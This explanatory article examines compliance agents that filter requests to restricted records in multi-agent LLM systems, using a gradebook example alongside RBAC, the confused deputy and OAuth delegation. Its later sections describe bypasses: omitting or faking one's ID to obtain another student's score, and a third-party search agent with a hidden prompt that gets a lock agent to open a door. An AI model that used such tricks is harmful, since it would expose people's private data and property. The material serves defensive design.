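# Compliance agents in multi-agent LLM systems: logging, request filtering, role-based redaction and the indirect queries they miss

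## Background: agents that answer questions from restricted records

Schools, hospitals, banks and employers keep records that some people may see more of than others. For example, a teacher may open the whole gradebook, but a student may see only their own row. For a long time, most people accessed such records through fixed forms and reports that programmers had prepared. With a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text, they can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers computed on the spot. The software that looks up the answers can usually read more of the records than the person asking is allowed to see, so requests and results need to be checked. One option is a compliance agent, an LLM agent that logs requests, filters them and redacts the results.

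Many of the restrictions come from law. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) bars schools that take federal education money from releasing a student's records without consent, apart from listed exceptions. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how health-care providers, insurers and their contractors use and share medical information about identifiable patients. Both laws also require record-keeping. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a J.P. Morgan AI Research paper, introduced the compliance agent under that name. Its test scenarios are modelled on these two laws and on American, Californian and European rules for financial and personal data.

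### Agents and tool calls

An LLM on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop and carries out some of what it writes. Karthikeyan and colleagues formalize this loop. At each step the agent has an observation x, a stored state w and a string of random bits r, which together determine its next action, a = π(x, w, r). If the action is "return y", the loop stops and y is the output. Any other action changes something in the agent's surroundings and yields a new observation, and the loop runs again. The random bits account for the LLM sampling its words from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to different actions. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model controls the process as it runs, from ordinary automated workflows, which follow code paths that a programmer fixed beforehand.

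The relevant actions are messages to other agents and tool calls. A tool call is model output that names a function and its arguments, such as "fetch the cell in this row and this column". The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model. The operator describes the model's job in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user types. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, each with its own system prompt and tools.

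A gradebook with five students will serve as the example throughout.

| Student | Score |
|---|---|
| S1 | 91 |
| S2 | 78 |
| S3 | 64 |
| S4 | 85 |
| S5 | 52 |

The class average is 74. S2 is the requester, the person for whom a query is made. S2 may see their own score, the class average and the value of the lowest score. The teacher may see everything.

Suppose S2 asks for the class average. An output agent, which deals with the user, passes the question to a computation agent, which can access the database. In Karthikeyan and colleagues' system, the computation agent first finds the right data with two further calls to a model. The first call receives the question and the names of the available datasets, and returns one name. The second receives the question, the column headers and the list of IDs, and returns the rows and columns to fetch, with −1 meaning "all". For the average, it should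 return every row and the score column. The agent then calls a tool, ordinary code that averages the five scores and returns 74, and the output agent reports this in a sentence. If S2 asked for their own score instead, the second call should return a single row, and a retrieval tool would fetch 78.

Both of these selection prompts have slots for the question and the layout of the data, but not for who is asking.

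The steps can also go wrong when nobody is attacking the system. Across 144 scenarios, the agents picked the right database in 94.5% of cases and the right subset in 98.6%. Some of the errors came from databases that shared column names, and others from similar identifiers such as EMP001 and EMPLOYEE001. In the gradebook, a similar error means fetching another student's score.

### Roles and permissions

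Role-based access control (RBAC) is a standard way of specifying who may read what. Administrators grant permissions to roles, such as nurse or teacher, and assign people to roles. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. The current version dates from 2012.

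*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines a role as a job function within an organisation and a permission as an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. The relation UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES assigns users to roles, and the relation PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES assigns permissions to roles. Both are many-to-many. A user opens a session, activates some of their roles, and has the combined permissions of those roles while the session lasts. When a teacher leaves a school, for example, the school deletes that teacher's entries in UA and does not need to change PA.

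For simplicity, the 2001 proposal limits users to human beings, though it notes that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". How to do that in practice is still unsettled. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper on the question, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the paper as open for comment.

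For databases, Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, write each permission as a triple of table, column and operation. If T is the set of tables, C the set of columns and O the set of operations (SELECT reads data, UPDATE changes them), the policy of a role r is a set

Π(r) ⊆ T × C × O.

An SQL query Y requires a set of triples, Perm(Y), and role r may run Y if and only if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π(r). Perm(Y) also covers columns that Y uses only to filter or sort. For example, a query that lists students with scores below 60 requires permission to read the score column, even though it doesn't return the scores.

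The teacher's policy for the gradebook is short:

Π(teacher) = {(scores, student, SELECT), (scores, score, SELECT)}.

The student's is more awkward. If it contains (scores, score, SELECT), S2 can read all five scores, and if it does not, S2 cannot read even the 78. The triples pick out columns, while S2's right is to one row. Fei and Yang had to add a condition on rows to cover such cases, and tried it only in a feasibility study on five databases, because writing and checking row rules by hand costs much more. A database can get the same effect with views, which are stored queries that behave like tables and which Ferraiolo and colleagues count among the objects a permission can protect. Let the view own_score contain only the logged-in student's row, and let class_summary contain the average and the lowest value. Then

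Π(student) = {(own_score, score, SELECT), (class_summary, average, SELECT), (class_summary, lowest, SELECT)},

and S2 can obtain 78, 74 and 52. The policy gives S2 the number 52 without the fact that it belongs to S5. Karthikeyan and colleagues draw the same line in one of their scenarios, where a participant in a clinical trial may learn the lowest compliance rate in the group, 63.61, but no other participant's identity or details.

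### Why the agent can read more than the requester may

To compute the class average, a program has to read all five scores, including the four that S2 may not see. Database views can handle this when the database owner knows the questions in advance. Asking in ordinary language is attractive because nobody has to anticipate the questions. The teacher may want the median this week and a list of everyone below 60 the next, and the same computation agent may serve the teacher, the students and the school office. The simple solution is to give that agent read access to the whole table. *AgentCrypt* does this in its design for computed answers, where the computation agent works on the full data in plain text.

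The database's own access control then no longer protects S5's records from S2, because every query arrives under the agent's credentials, which cover every row. The database therefore handles a question from S2 the same way as one from the teacher.

A designer can avoid the gap altogether by giving the agent no wider access than the person using it. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes such an agent, which works on a company data platform of about 70,000 datasets. Employees can query only the tables they already have permission to query. When an employee lacks permission, the agent says so or uses other data that the employee may access. This pass-through arrangement suits analysts, who tend to have broad permissions over whole tables. It suits S2 less well, because S2 can get the class average only if someone at the school has already built class_summary.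 The same limit applies to any patient or customer who may see only one row and a few statistics.

### Where a rule can act, and what enforces it

If the agent has the wider permissions, a restriction can apply before the agent reads the data, while it computes the answer, or before it releases the answer.

Before reading the table, the system can check a request against the policy using only the question and the requester's identity. This is enough to refuse S2's request for S5's score before any private value leaves the table. But the check can't prevent later errors. If S2 asks for S2's own score, the request is legitimate and passes, but the computation agent may still fetch the wrong row.

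During the computation, the system can track which cells the agent has fetched. Code inside the retrieval tool can limit which rows the agent can fetch, or it can keep a list of everything that has entered the agent's context, the text the model is working on. If the agent fetched S5's row, the list includes it, whatever the question was.

A check just before release can compare the data used in the answer with what the recipient may see, because the answer exists and the recipient is known by then. Karthikeyan and colleagues put this check in a security wrapper, which is ordinary program code around the agent. The wrapper blocks the output if the model has queried data that the recipient may not see. Applied strictly, this rule would also keep the class average from S2, who may not see four of its five inputs. They therefore allow for approved tools whose results have their own access policy,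 such as an average that the whole class may read. A check this late is also not enough on its own, because the private values are already in the agent's context and can leak by another route, such as a message to another agent or stored memory.

At each of these points, the rule can be program code or an instruction in a prompt. Suppose the school writes into the system prompt that the agent must never reveal another student's score. This instruction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities, so it makes a refusal more likely, but a different phrasing of the question or different random bits r can still produce the forbidden action. In code, the same rule is a condition that returns an error unless the requester is a teacher or the row belongs to the requester. Nothing the model writes can change the outcome, provided that the code gets the requester's identity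 from the login and not from the conversation. Databases have long worked this way. MySQL, for example, returns error 1142 when a query lacks the necessary permission.

Writing the rules into the prompt still has some advantages. Much of what an organisation wants to forbid exists only as prose, and RBAC in its 2001 form cannot state a prohibition; it lists grants and refuses everything else. A model can apply the prose as written to a question in ordinary language and explain the refusal. Enforcing the rules in code can also be safe but unhelpful. Fei and Yang describe a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The model writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because it touches employee data that the analyst may not read. No data leaks, but the analyst is left with an error, where a better system would have declined in plain words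 or found a permitted way to answer.

They conclude that the database should still enforce access and that a model's judgement about requests is a useful addition. Karthikeyan and colleagues are stricter. They argue that in regulated settings any attack success rate above zero is unacceptable, so security should not depend on a model. Even a small failure rate adds up over many requests. If an instruction in a prompt stops 99% of forbidden requests, and each request is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real requests are not independent, and assuming they are probably makes the prompt look more effective than it is, because a person who finds a wording that works can use it again.

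## The compliance agent: its place, its instructions and its three tasks

In the simplest form of *AgentCrypt*, the output agent both answers users and filters their queries. Karthikeyan and colleagues tell it to filter out queries that one user asks on behalf of another, and give it a tool, no_output, for refusing. They also describe a variant, which they think makes more sense in practice, where a separate compliance agent does the filtering. This agent sits between the output agent and the computation agent and has three tasks: logging all requests, filtering requests, and "any additional role-based redaction". The first version of the paper, from December 2025, has "reduction" instead of "redaction", probably by mistake, and the 2026 revision corrects it.

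Karthikeyan and colleagues want the compliance agent only to identify queries for which privacy rules may be relevant. They explicitly exclude legal analysis from its role, so it doesn't determine whether a disclosure complies with FERPA or HIPAA.

### How a request travels

The design uses public-key encryption. Each party has a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message to that party, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. The compliance agent has its own pair. So does S2, the student in the gradebook example, who gives both keys to the output agent along with the question. In the December 2025 version, a request for S2's own score goes through these steps:

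1. The output agent sends the whole query and its reference number to the compliance agent. It also sends the ID of the person whose information S2 wants, which in this case is S2.
2. The compliance agent checks the query against S2's role. If it finds a privacy violation, it calls no_output and stops, and the output agent tells S2 that the information is restricted.
3. Otherwise, the compliance agent forwards the query and the ID to the computation agent, which also gets the compliance agent's key. Only the public half is necessary for this.
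4. The computation agent picks the dataset and the cell, fetches 78 and encrypts it to the compliance agent.
5. The compliance agent decrypts the result and calls the tool forward, which encrypts the 78 again, this time to S2.
6. The output agent decrypts the 78 with S2's secret key and reports it in a sentence.

An answered question therefore takes four messages between agents, where the simpler setup takes two.

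The computation agent does no checking of its own. Its instructions cover finding the data and encrypting the result, but not who may see what. If no dataset fits the question, it should return "None" to the output agent. This line looks like a leftover from the simpler setup, since the computation agent's queries now come from the compliance agent. Taken literally, it means the reply would skip the compliance agent. The reply contains no private data, but a log kept by the compliance agent would miss it.

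Adding the compliance agent also changes whose key protects the answer. The December 2025 version includes another variant, without this agent, in which a security wrapper encrypts a retrieved value to the person it describes, whoever asked for it. If S2 asks for S5's score there and nothing blocks the request, S2 receives a ciphertext that only S5 can open. With the compliance agent, the computation agent encrypts the 52 to the compliance agent, which then encrypts it to the output agent that sent the query. The printed instructions don't use S5's key, so a wrong decision in step 2 would give S2 the score. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that privacy held in every test, but these instructions alone would not explain that result.

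### What the revised version changes

The 2026 revision puts a wrapper between each pair of neighbouring agents, so there is one on either side of the compliance agent. Calling the forward tool now activates the wrapper, which does the encryption that the tool used to do itself.

In the revised version, keys belong to policies and no longer to individual people. If a result falls under policy X, the wrapper encrypts it with the key for X, and a user who holds only the key for policy Y can't open it, regardless of what the agents decided. General statistics, such as the class average, have their own global policy.

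In the revised description, the compliance agent still decrypts results. However, Karthikeyan and colleagues add that the setup "could involve multiple policies", one allowing the compliance agent to decrypt and another allowing only the human to. Under the human-only policy, the compliance agent couldn't redact the results it passed on because it couldn't read them.

### The instructions

The December 2025 version prints the instructions for the three agents in full, but the revision leaves them out. The compliance agent's instructions are a single paragraph that casts it as "a privacy compliance manager" and lists its inputs: the query number, the full query and, from the output agent, "its role and its description".

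In the experiments, the role and its description came from a file with an entry for each scenario. In the clinical-trial scenario, for example, the role gives the participant's ID, and the description states what that participant may learn. For the gradebook, the role would be "Student S2" and the description would be a sentence on what students may see. The access policy therefore has general rules in the compliance agent's prompt and specific ones in the role description.

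The compliance agent can safely rely on the output agent for the recipient's role when that role is set in advance in a file. In a real school, though, the output agent reads whatever users type. If a student claimed to be the teacher and the output agent accepted the claim, it could pass the false role on to the compliance agent. The revised version suggests using certificates from a trusted identity provider to establish who will receive a result.

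The instructions define two kinds of privacy violation. The first is giving the human "any entry of a column" that belongs to a user ID other than their own. The second is revealing anything about a person's rank on any attribute, such as the ID of whoever ranks highest or lowest in some field. The instructions allow information about the requester.

These rules settle the plain cases. S2 may be told the 78, but not S5's 52 or who came last. It is less clear what should happen if the teacher asks for S5's score. The rule on individual values forbids the answer because the teacher isn't S5, yet the teacher is entitled to see the whole table. The teacher's role description would presumably allow the answer, but the instructions don't specify which takes precedence. The same conflict would arise in an employee database that Karthikeyan and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, where managers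 may see their employees' pay.

S2 might also ask for their own position in the class, which is information about both a ranking and S2. Or S2 might ask for the lowest score. That score, 52, is an entry in a column and belongs to S5, but the answer would name nobody, and the test data treat this kind of question as permitted. A sensible person would probably get all of these right, and a capable model often would too, but they would be relying on their idea of what the school wants, because the text doesn't settle the matter.

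Another problem is that the compliance agent decides before there is an answer, while the rules define a violation by what the human receives. The agent therefore has to predict what the answer will reveal. This is easy for "What is S5's score?", which contains the ID. "Who has the lowest score?" contains no ID, so the output agent has none to pass on in step 1. In the tests, the compliance agent let ranking queries like this through, despite the explicit rule against them.

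The compliance agent must forward any query that isn't a violation ("you WILL forward the query"). A request that fits neither description of a violation therefore passes, even if nobody thought of it when writing the rules. RBAC has the opposite default and refuses whatever the policy does not grant. The compliance agent also cannot ask what the user meant or send a doubtful case to a person. The capitals in "WILL" are presumably there to stop the model from refusing harmless questions, but they also make disclosure more likely in borderline cases.

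### What happened to logging and redaction

Filtering is the only one of the three tasks that the instructions spell out. Neither of the two tools they mention, no_output and forward, writes to a log, and the instructions don't specify what to record, where to keep it or who may read it. A programmer could easily add logging to the code that passes messages between the agents. That would be more dependable than asking a model to do it, but it would not require a compliance agent.

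The compliance agent has no instructions for redaction either. When a result comes back, it only has to encrypt the result and send it on. It doesn't have to compare the result with the question, remove a name or round a number. If the computation agent fetched S3's 64 by mistake, the compliance agent would forward it to S2 and would struggle to notice the error, because a bare number doesn't show whose it is.

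It isn't clear what the agent was supposed to redact. In their overview of the variants, Karthikeyan and colleagues write that it should "filter or redact queries before they are processed", which would mean cutting the forbidden part out of a question. If S2 asked for both their own score and S5's, for example, the agent would pass on only the request for S2's. Redacting a result would happen after the computation. The instructions provide for neither kind of redaction, so the agent can only forward S2's whole question or refuse it. The reported findings on the agent concern which queries it let through, and include no test of logging or redaction.

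### How it differs from other filters

Several other components can inspect or direct the traffic between a user and a database. The table shows how each would typically handle the question "What is S5's score?" if the computation agent can access the whole gradebook.

| Component | What it examines | If S2 asks | If the teacher asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety classifier | Text, for categories such as threats or sexual content | Passes | Passes |
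| Data-loss scanner | Outgoing text and files, for sensitive material such as card numbers | Passes | Passes |
| Database permission check | The database query and the credentials that come with it | Passes | Passes |
| Orchestrator | The task and the available agents | Sends it to the computation agent | Sends it to the computation agent |
| Compliance agent | The question, the requester's role and the role's description | Should refuse | Should forward |

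A polite question about a score contains nothing for a content-safety classifier to flag. Whether S2 may have the answer depends on identity and permissions, which practitioners usually handle separately. For instance, *Securing Azure AI Agents* (SudhaS, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's developer blog, covers agent identities, RBAC and guardrails as distinct controls.

Data-loss scanners look for material that is sensitive in itself. Microsoft's *cloud security* forum distinguishes data loss prevention, which protects sensitive data, from insider risk management, which looks for risky behaviour by users. A score of 52 doesn't fit either category well. It is sensitive when sent to S2 but routine when sent to the teacher, and a single request for it is hardly suspicious. A school could set up a scanner to catch an export of the whole gradebook, but a two-digit number in a sentence gives the scanner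 little to match.

The database permission check is exact and would refuse S2 if the query came with S2's own credentials, but here it comes with the computation agent's. Karthikeyan and colleagues also object to checks at the point of access because an agent can later reuse what it has fetched, for example by sharing its context or storing the data. The compliance agent's filter has the same limitation. The compliance agent could check again when the result comes back, but its instructions don't tell it to.

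An orchestrator assigns work to other agents. In Project Perception, Microsoft's multi-agent security system, the orchestrator routes the work and a separate product, Agent 365, handles identity and governance, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*. The compliance agent in *AgentCrypt*'s variant resembles an orchestrator in that all traffic passes through it, but it has only one place to send a query and decides only whether to send it. A designer could merge the two roles, but the component responsible for completing a task would then also approve each step of it.

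### Commercial guardian agents

Some companies now sell AI agents that supervise other AI agents. On October 19, 2026, Microsoft added a team of "Guardian Agents" to Project Perception. The announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presents the new features as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) explains how they work. Each agent in a company gets a risk score, which Microsoft's security tools update continuously. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. When the score changes, the Guardian Agents investigate, and they can recommend containment or apply it themselves. People still control the policies and the approval rules. *Microsoft expands Project Perception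 to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system also leaves a record for later review.

As with the compliance agent, one agent supervises another and can intervene, and there is a record afterwards. But the compliance agent examines every request, whereas the Guardian Agents act when risk changes. A computation agent normally reads the whole gradebook all day, so one question from S2 about S5 probably wouldn't look like drift.

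The restrictions that come with a rising score are also poorly suited to the gradebook, where the harm comes from reading data. Riley reports that a risky agent might first lose the ability to change anything while keeping its read access, which helps against an agent that deletes files or sends payments.

Dynamic Permissions, another feature of the same release, is more relevant. It gives an agent temporary access for a single task and never more authority than the person it works for. Like the pass-through access of OpenAI's data agent, this would prevent S2 from seeing S5's score, but it would also rule out computing the class average from the individual scores.

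Bitdefender's AI Guardian is closer to the compliance agent in its timing. *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a tool for blocking malicious actions, especially by agents that an attacker has manipulated. However, S2 can ask about S5 without manipulating anything.

It is hard to judge from announcements how well the Guardian Agents work. On its product page for Project Perception, Microsoft assures customers that they set the guardrails and approve high-impact actions. In August 2026, before the Guardian Agents arrived, a United Nations University article noted that the governance mechanisms in the documentation still needed testing under real-world conditions.

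### Is a separate agent worth it?

Karthikeyan and colleagues give little argument for moving the filter into its own agent, but there are some good reasons to do so.

One reason to use a separate compliance agent is separation of duties, the principle that the employee who requests a payment should not also approve it. The output agent's job is to help the user, and its context can include a long conversation full of pleading or pressure. The compliance agent gets only the query and the role, so there is less to sway it. The separation is incomplete, though, because the output agent passes on the entire query, including any manipulative instructions. If both agents run on the same model, wording that fools one may well fool the other. In an essay that Riley quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues for keeping safeguards outside the model and writes that the most trustworthy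 system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least." Adding a second model is at best a partial step toward such a system.

A separate compliance agent also means the school has only one prompt to edit when its policy changes. The school might have separate assistants for students, parents and staff, all drawing on the same records. If each output agent did its own filtering, each would need a copy of the rules, and sooner or later someone would update one copy and forget the others.

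Because the rules are in plain language, a school registrar can read and correct them without a programmer, but no software checks the wording. The published ranking rule forbids revealing "the ranking of a particular with respect to any of the attributes". A model can probably guess that the word missing after "particular" is "user". The gap exposed by the teacher's request for S5's score is more serious, and it would be easy to overlook until a teacher complained.

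The most obvious drawback is delay. Each answered question needs two more messages, and the compliance agent's model has to run at least twice, to judge the query and later to call forward. The agents also have more opportunities to get stuck. In baseline tests without a compliance agent, about 3.5% of 144 scenarios ended in runtime errors, mostly loops in which an agent kept repeating a tool call or asking its neighbour for clarification. *AgentCrypt* stops such loops with timeouts and a turn limit, which protects the data but leaves the user without an answer.

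The compliance agent is also one more party with access to the plaintext. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which Karthikeyan and colleagues argue for encryption because agents in the middle of a chain should not see private data. In their loan application example, a request for a credit score passes through three intermediaries, and encryption lets them carry the score without reading it. The compliance agent is also an intermediary, but it decrypts what it carries. Karthikeyan and colleagues also warn that in a chain of five agents, a wrongly retrieved record can end up in the memory or audit logs of all five.

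In the December 2025 version, the exposure is worse because every user's results pass through the compliance agent under the same key pair. A thief with access to the encrypted messages could use the agent's secret key to read everyone's answers, whereas S2's secret key would reveal only those meant for S2.

Keeping policy in one place also creates a single point of failure. If the compliance agent stops working, nobody gets an answer, including the teacher. A mistake in its prompt affects all users at once.

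If the compliance agent only filters queries, the school could avoid exposing plaintext results to it. The agent needs the question and the requester's role to decide whether to forward a query, but not the answer. The result could be encrypted so that only the requester's key can decrypt it, as the revised version allows, and S2's 78 would never enter the compliance agent's context. Giving the agent access to results makes sense only if it will check or redact them, and the published instructions include neither task.

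## Requests made on behalf of another person

An on-behalf-of request is one that a person or agent makes in the name of another, such as "I'm asking for S5. What was the score?" typed into the school's assistant. The person typing might be S5's mother, who is entitled to the answer, or S2, a curious classmate who isn't. The request might also come from another agent, such as a tutoring program that passes on a question with no record of who first asked it. The right response depends on where the request came from, which a filter can't determine from the wording alone.

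Legitimate delegates have different kinds of rights. In American schools, FERPA gives parents access to a student's records until the student turns 18 or goes to college, so S5's mother may be using a right of her own. A teacher's assistant relies on the teacher's right, and a friend who collects S5's results relies on S5's. A right can also cover only some of a person's data. In an employee database that Karthikeyan and colleagues built for their tests, an employee and everyone above them in the reporting line could see the employee's pay, but only the employee could see their attendance record. Whether a manager's question about a named employee is legitimate therefore depends on which column the manager asks about.

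The identity of the original requester can be lost even within a single system. In *AgentCrypt*'s variant with a compliance agent, the computation agent sees the compliance agent as the sender of every query. It therefore cannot tell whether S2 or the teacher asked "What is S5's score?" unless the question includes the requester's ID.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user learned the name of the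 billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

Every part of the system had worked as its programmers intended, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission for SYSX, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but rejects the idea because SYSX contained other sensitive files, the list of such files could grow, and someone with proper access to the directory might have a good reason to send output there. Tymshare tried adding a command that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

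Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Each user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who was not allowed to write to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

The computation agent is much like the compiler when it uses its access to the whole gradebook to look up S5's score on S2's behalf. Without that access, it could not compute the class average. A designer could instead run the averaging tool with the agent's credentials and the retrieval tool with the requester's. The averaging tool would then have to reject a selection of one row, because averaging S5's row alone would reveal S5's score of 52.

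A chain of agents gives an attacker more agents to trick into misusing their access. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a system that includes an agent for a smart lock. The user installs a third-party web-search agent whose hidden system prompt tells it to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts the request to the other agents, and the lock agent opens the door. The same attack works with a benign search agent if an attacker plants the instruction in content that the agent retrieves. The proposed defence is mandatory access control, in which fixed rules outside the model govern what one agent's message can make another do.

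Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to carry out the user's request. This definition covers the front door example, because searching the web doesn't require opening the door. It fits the gradebook less well, because when S2 asks for S5's score, fetching S5's row is exactly what the request requires and so doesn't count as escalation. Ji and colleagues treat malicious users as a source of injected instructions, but S2's question doesn't contain any. A system for restricted records also has to establish who the user is and what that person may see.

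### Claimed and authenticated identity

A filter that relies on the text of a question to identify the requester can miss requests for another person's data. In *AgentCrypt*'s two-agent setup, the output agent rejects "I am user X. What is Y's information?" If the user leaves out the first sentence, the system can answer, encrypting the result with Y's key.

In that setup the loophole does little harm, because X can't open the result. Karthikeyan and colleagues use the example to show why encryption matters. In the variant where a wrapper encrypts each value for the person it describes, they drop the refusal, and even "My ID is Y. What is X's score?" gets an answer that only X can open. Without the encryption, S2 could get S5's score just by leaving out their own ID.

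S2 could also lie and write "I am S5. What is my score?" A filter that compares the requester's claimed ID with the ID whose score is requested would allow this, because both are S5.

A separate role field works better than relying on users to state their own ID. In tests of the compliance agent, when the field contained X, the agent blocked "What is Y's information?" and allowed "What is X's information?", so users could no longer get around the filter by leaving out their ID. Outside an experiment, though, the field's reliability depends on how it is filled in.

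An authenticated identity comes from a check that doesn't depend on the conversation, such as a password, a certificate or a signed token that a server can verify. Possession of a key can serve the same purpose. When *AgentCrypt* encrypts S5's score to S5, it doesn't need to identify the requester, because only someone with S5's secret key can read the answer. S5's mother can't read it unless she also has the key. Authentication establishes that the person at the keyboard is S5's mother, but the school still needs a way to record whom she may act for.

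### Proving delegation with a token

Web services already have a way to handle requests made on behalf of another person. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to a user's data, such as letting a travel app read a calendar. The application receives an access token from an authorization server and presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an extension that lets a service trade one token for another suited to the next service it calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693.

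A service that wants a new token sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf it is asking. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. The server validates the request, applies its policy and issues the new token. The token's "subject" is the person whose authority the agent is using. The term is easy to confuse with "data subject", the person the data describes. If S2 asks about S5, the token's subject is S2.

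Jones and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only S2, and the database can't tell the agent from S2. Under delegation, the token identifies both S2 and the agent, so the database can apply rules to each. Delegation requires an actor token. If the agents in the gradebook example exchanged tokens at every step, the one that reached the database might contain:

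```
{
  "sub": "S2",
  "aud": "gradebook",
  "scope": "own_score class_summary",
  "act": {
    "sub": "computation-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "compliance-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "output-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

`sub` is the subject, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists what the token can be used for. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. With this token, a request for S5's row should fail even if all three agents have been fooled, as long as the database checks the token and doesn't fall back on the computation agent's own permissions.

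Jones and colleagues require the database to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in the nested entries as "informational only". If the school learns that someone has tampered with the output agent, it therefore can't have the database reject tokens because that agent appears further down the chain. Instead, the authorization server has to stop issuing such tokens. Tokens already issued may keep working, because revoking the original token doesn't generally revoke those derived from it. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in one of the standard's examples is valid for only a minute.

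Another claim, `may_act`, identifies a party allowed to act for the subject. If S5 wants a friend to collect the results, S5's token can name the friend, and the authorization server can check this before it issues a delegation token. S2 can still say they are asking on S5's behalf, but has no such token to present.

### Proposals for AI agents

Token exchange starts from a subject token that the service already has. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, point out that the standard doesn't specify how to get that token or how to ask users whether they want a particular agent to act for them. They propose a procedure for both:

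1. The agent gives its ID to the application that the user is working with.
2. The application sends the user to the authorization server, with the agent's ID in a field called `requested_actor`.
3. The user logs in and agrees. The server returns a short-lived code tied to the user, the application and the agent.
4. The application sends back the code together with a token that authenticates the agent.
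5. The server checks that this is the agent the user agreed to, and issues an access token that identifies the user, the application and the agent.

The proposal makes consent central but specifies only that the server "MAY" show a consent screen, which a school adopting the proposal would want to make compulsory. The proposal also assumes that users own the data, as they do with their own email or calendar. S2 can consent to an agent reading S2's score but not S5's, so the school still has to decide who may read what.

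Proposals like this one are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. This one expired in February 2026, but many others have followed. According to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the group responsible for OAuth added agents acting for users to its official remit in June 2026, and several dozen individual drafts now deal with some part of the problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), whose authors include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents without defining new protocols. An IETF working group has since adopted this draft and continues it under another name.

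Much of the remaining work concerns long chains of agents. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for a single trust domain and a few handovers, and don't adequately verify authority that agents keep passing on. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different types of token have no consistent way to represent the actor. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim that would let a recipient verify the chain cryptographically.

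A school whose agents all use one authorization server may not need this, but it becomes important when the tutoring program belongs to another company. If that program's question about S5 arrives without a verifiable token, the school has no good way to work out who asked. It can give the information it would give anyone, such as the opening hours, and refuse the rest.

### When a teacher's assistant asks

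Suppose a teacher's assistant asks for S5's score while checking marks. The output agent in the two-agent setup should refuse because the assistant's ID isn't S5. The compliance agent's instructions also forbid disclosing another person's data, although a role description might lead the model to make an exception. If the answer is encrypted for S5, the assistant can't read it.

The filter compares the requester with the data subject, but the assistant's right comes from a third person, the teacher. A rule against writing to SYSX would have caused the same problem in Hardy's compiler, because it would have blocked people who were entitled to write there.

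The school could give assistants their own role, with permission to read scores. The assistant would then be the token's subject and the agent would be the actor. Or the teacher could delegate access for a week, with the teacher as the subject and the assistant as the actor. But once the assistant uses an agent, that agent becomes the current actor and the assistant moves into the nested history, which the database must ignore when deciding whether to allow access. Any limit on the assistant, such as access to scores but not to disciplinary notes, must therefore be in the token's scope. A role is simpler for a permanent assistant.

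| Check | S2 asks for S5's score | The assistant asks for S5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the requester's ID with the data subject's | Refuses | Refuses |
| Encrypt the answer to the data subject | S2 can't read it | The assistant can't read it |
| Encrypt the answer under a policy that includes assistants | S2 can't read it | The assistant reads 52 |
| Check the authenticated role or delegation at the database | Refuses | Returns 52 |

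Karthikeyan and colleagues' employee database shows that encryption by policy can accommodate rights to see other people's records. In some tests, the prompt asked for every employee's salary, but the requester could decrypt only the salaries of their direct reports. A school would have to write a suitable policy first, but it would also need one for a human clerk.

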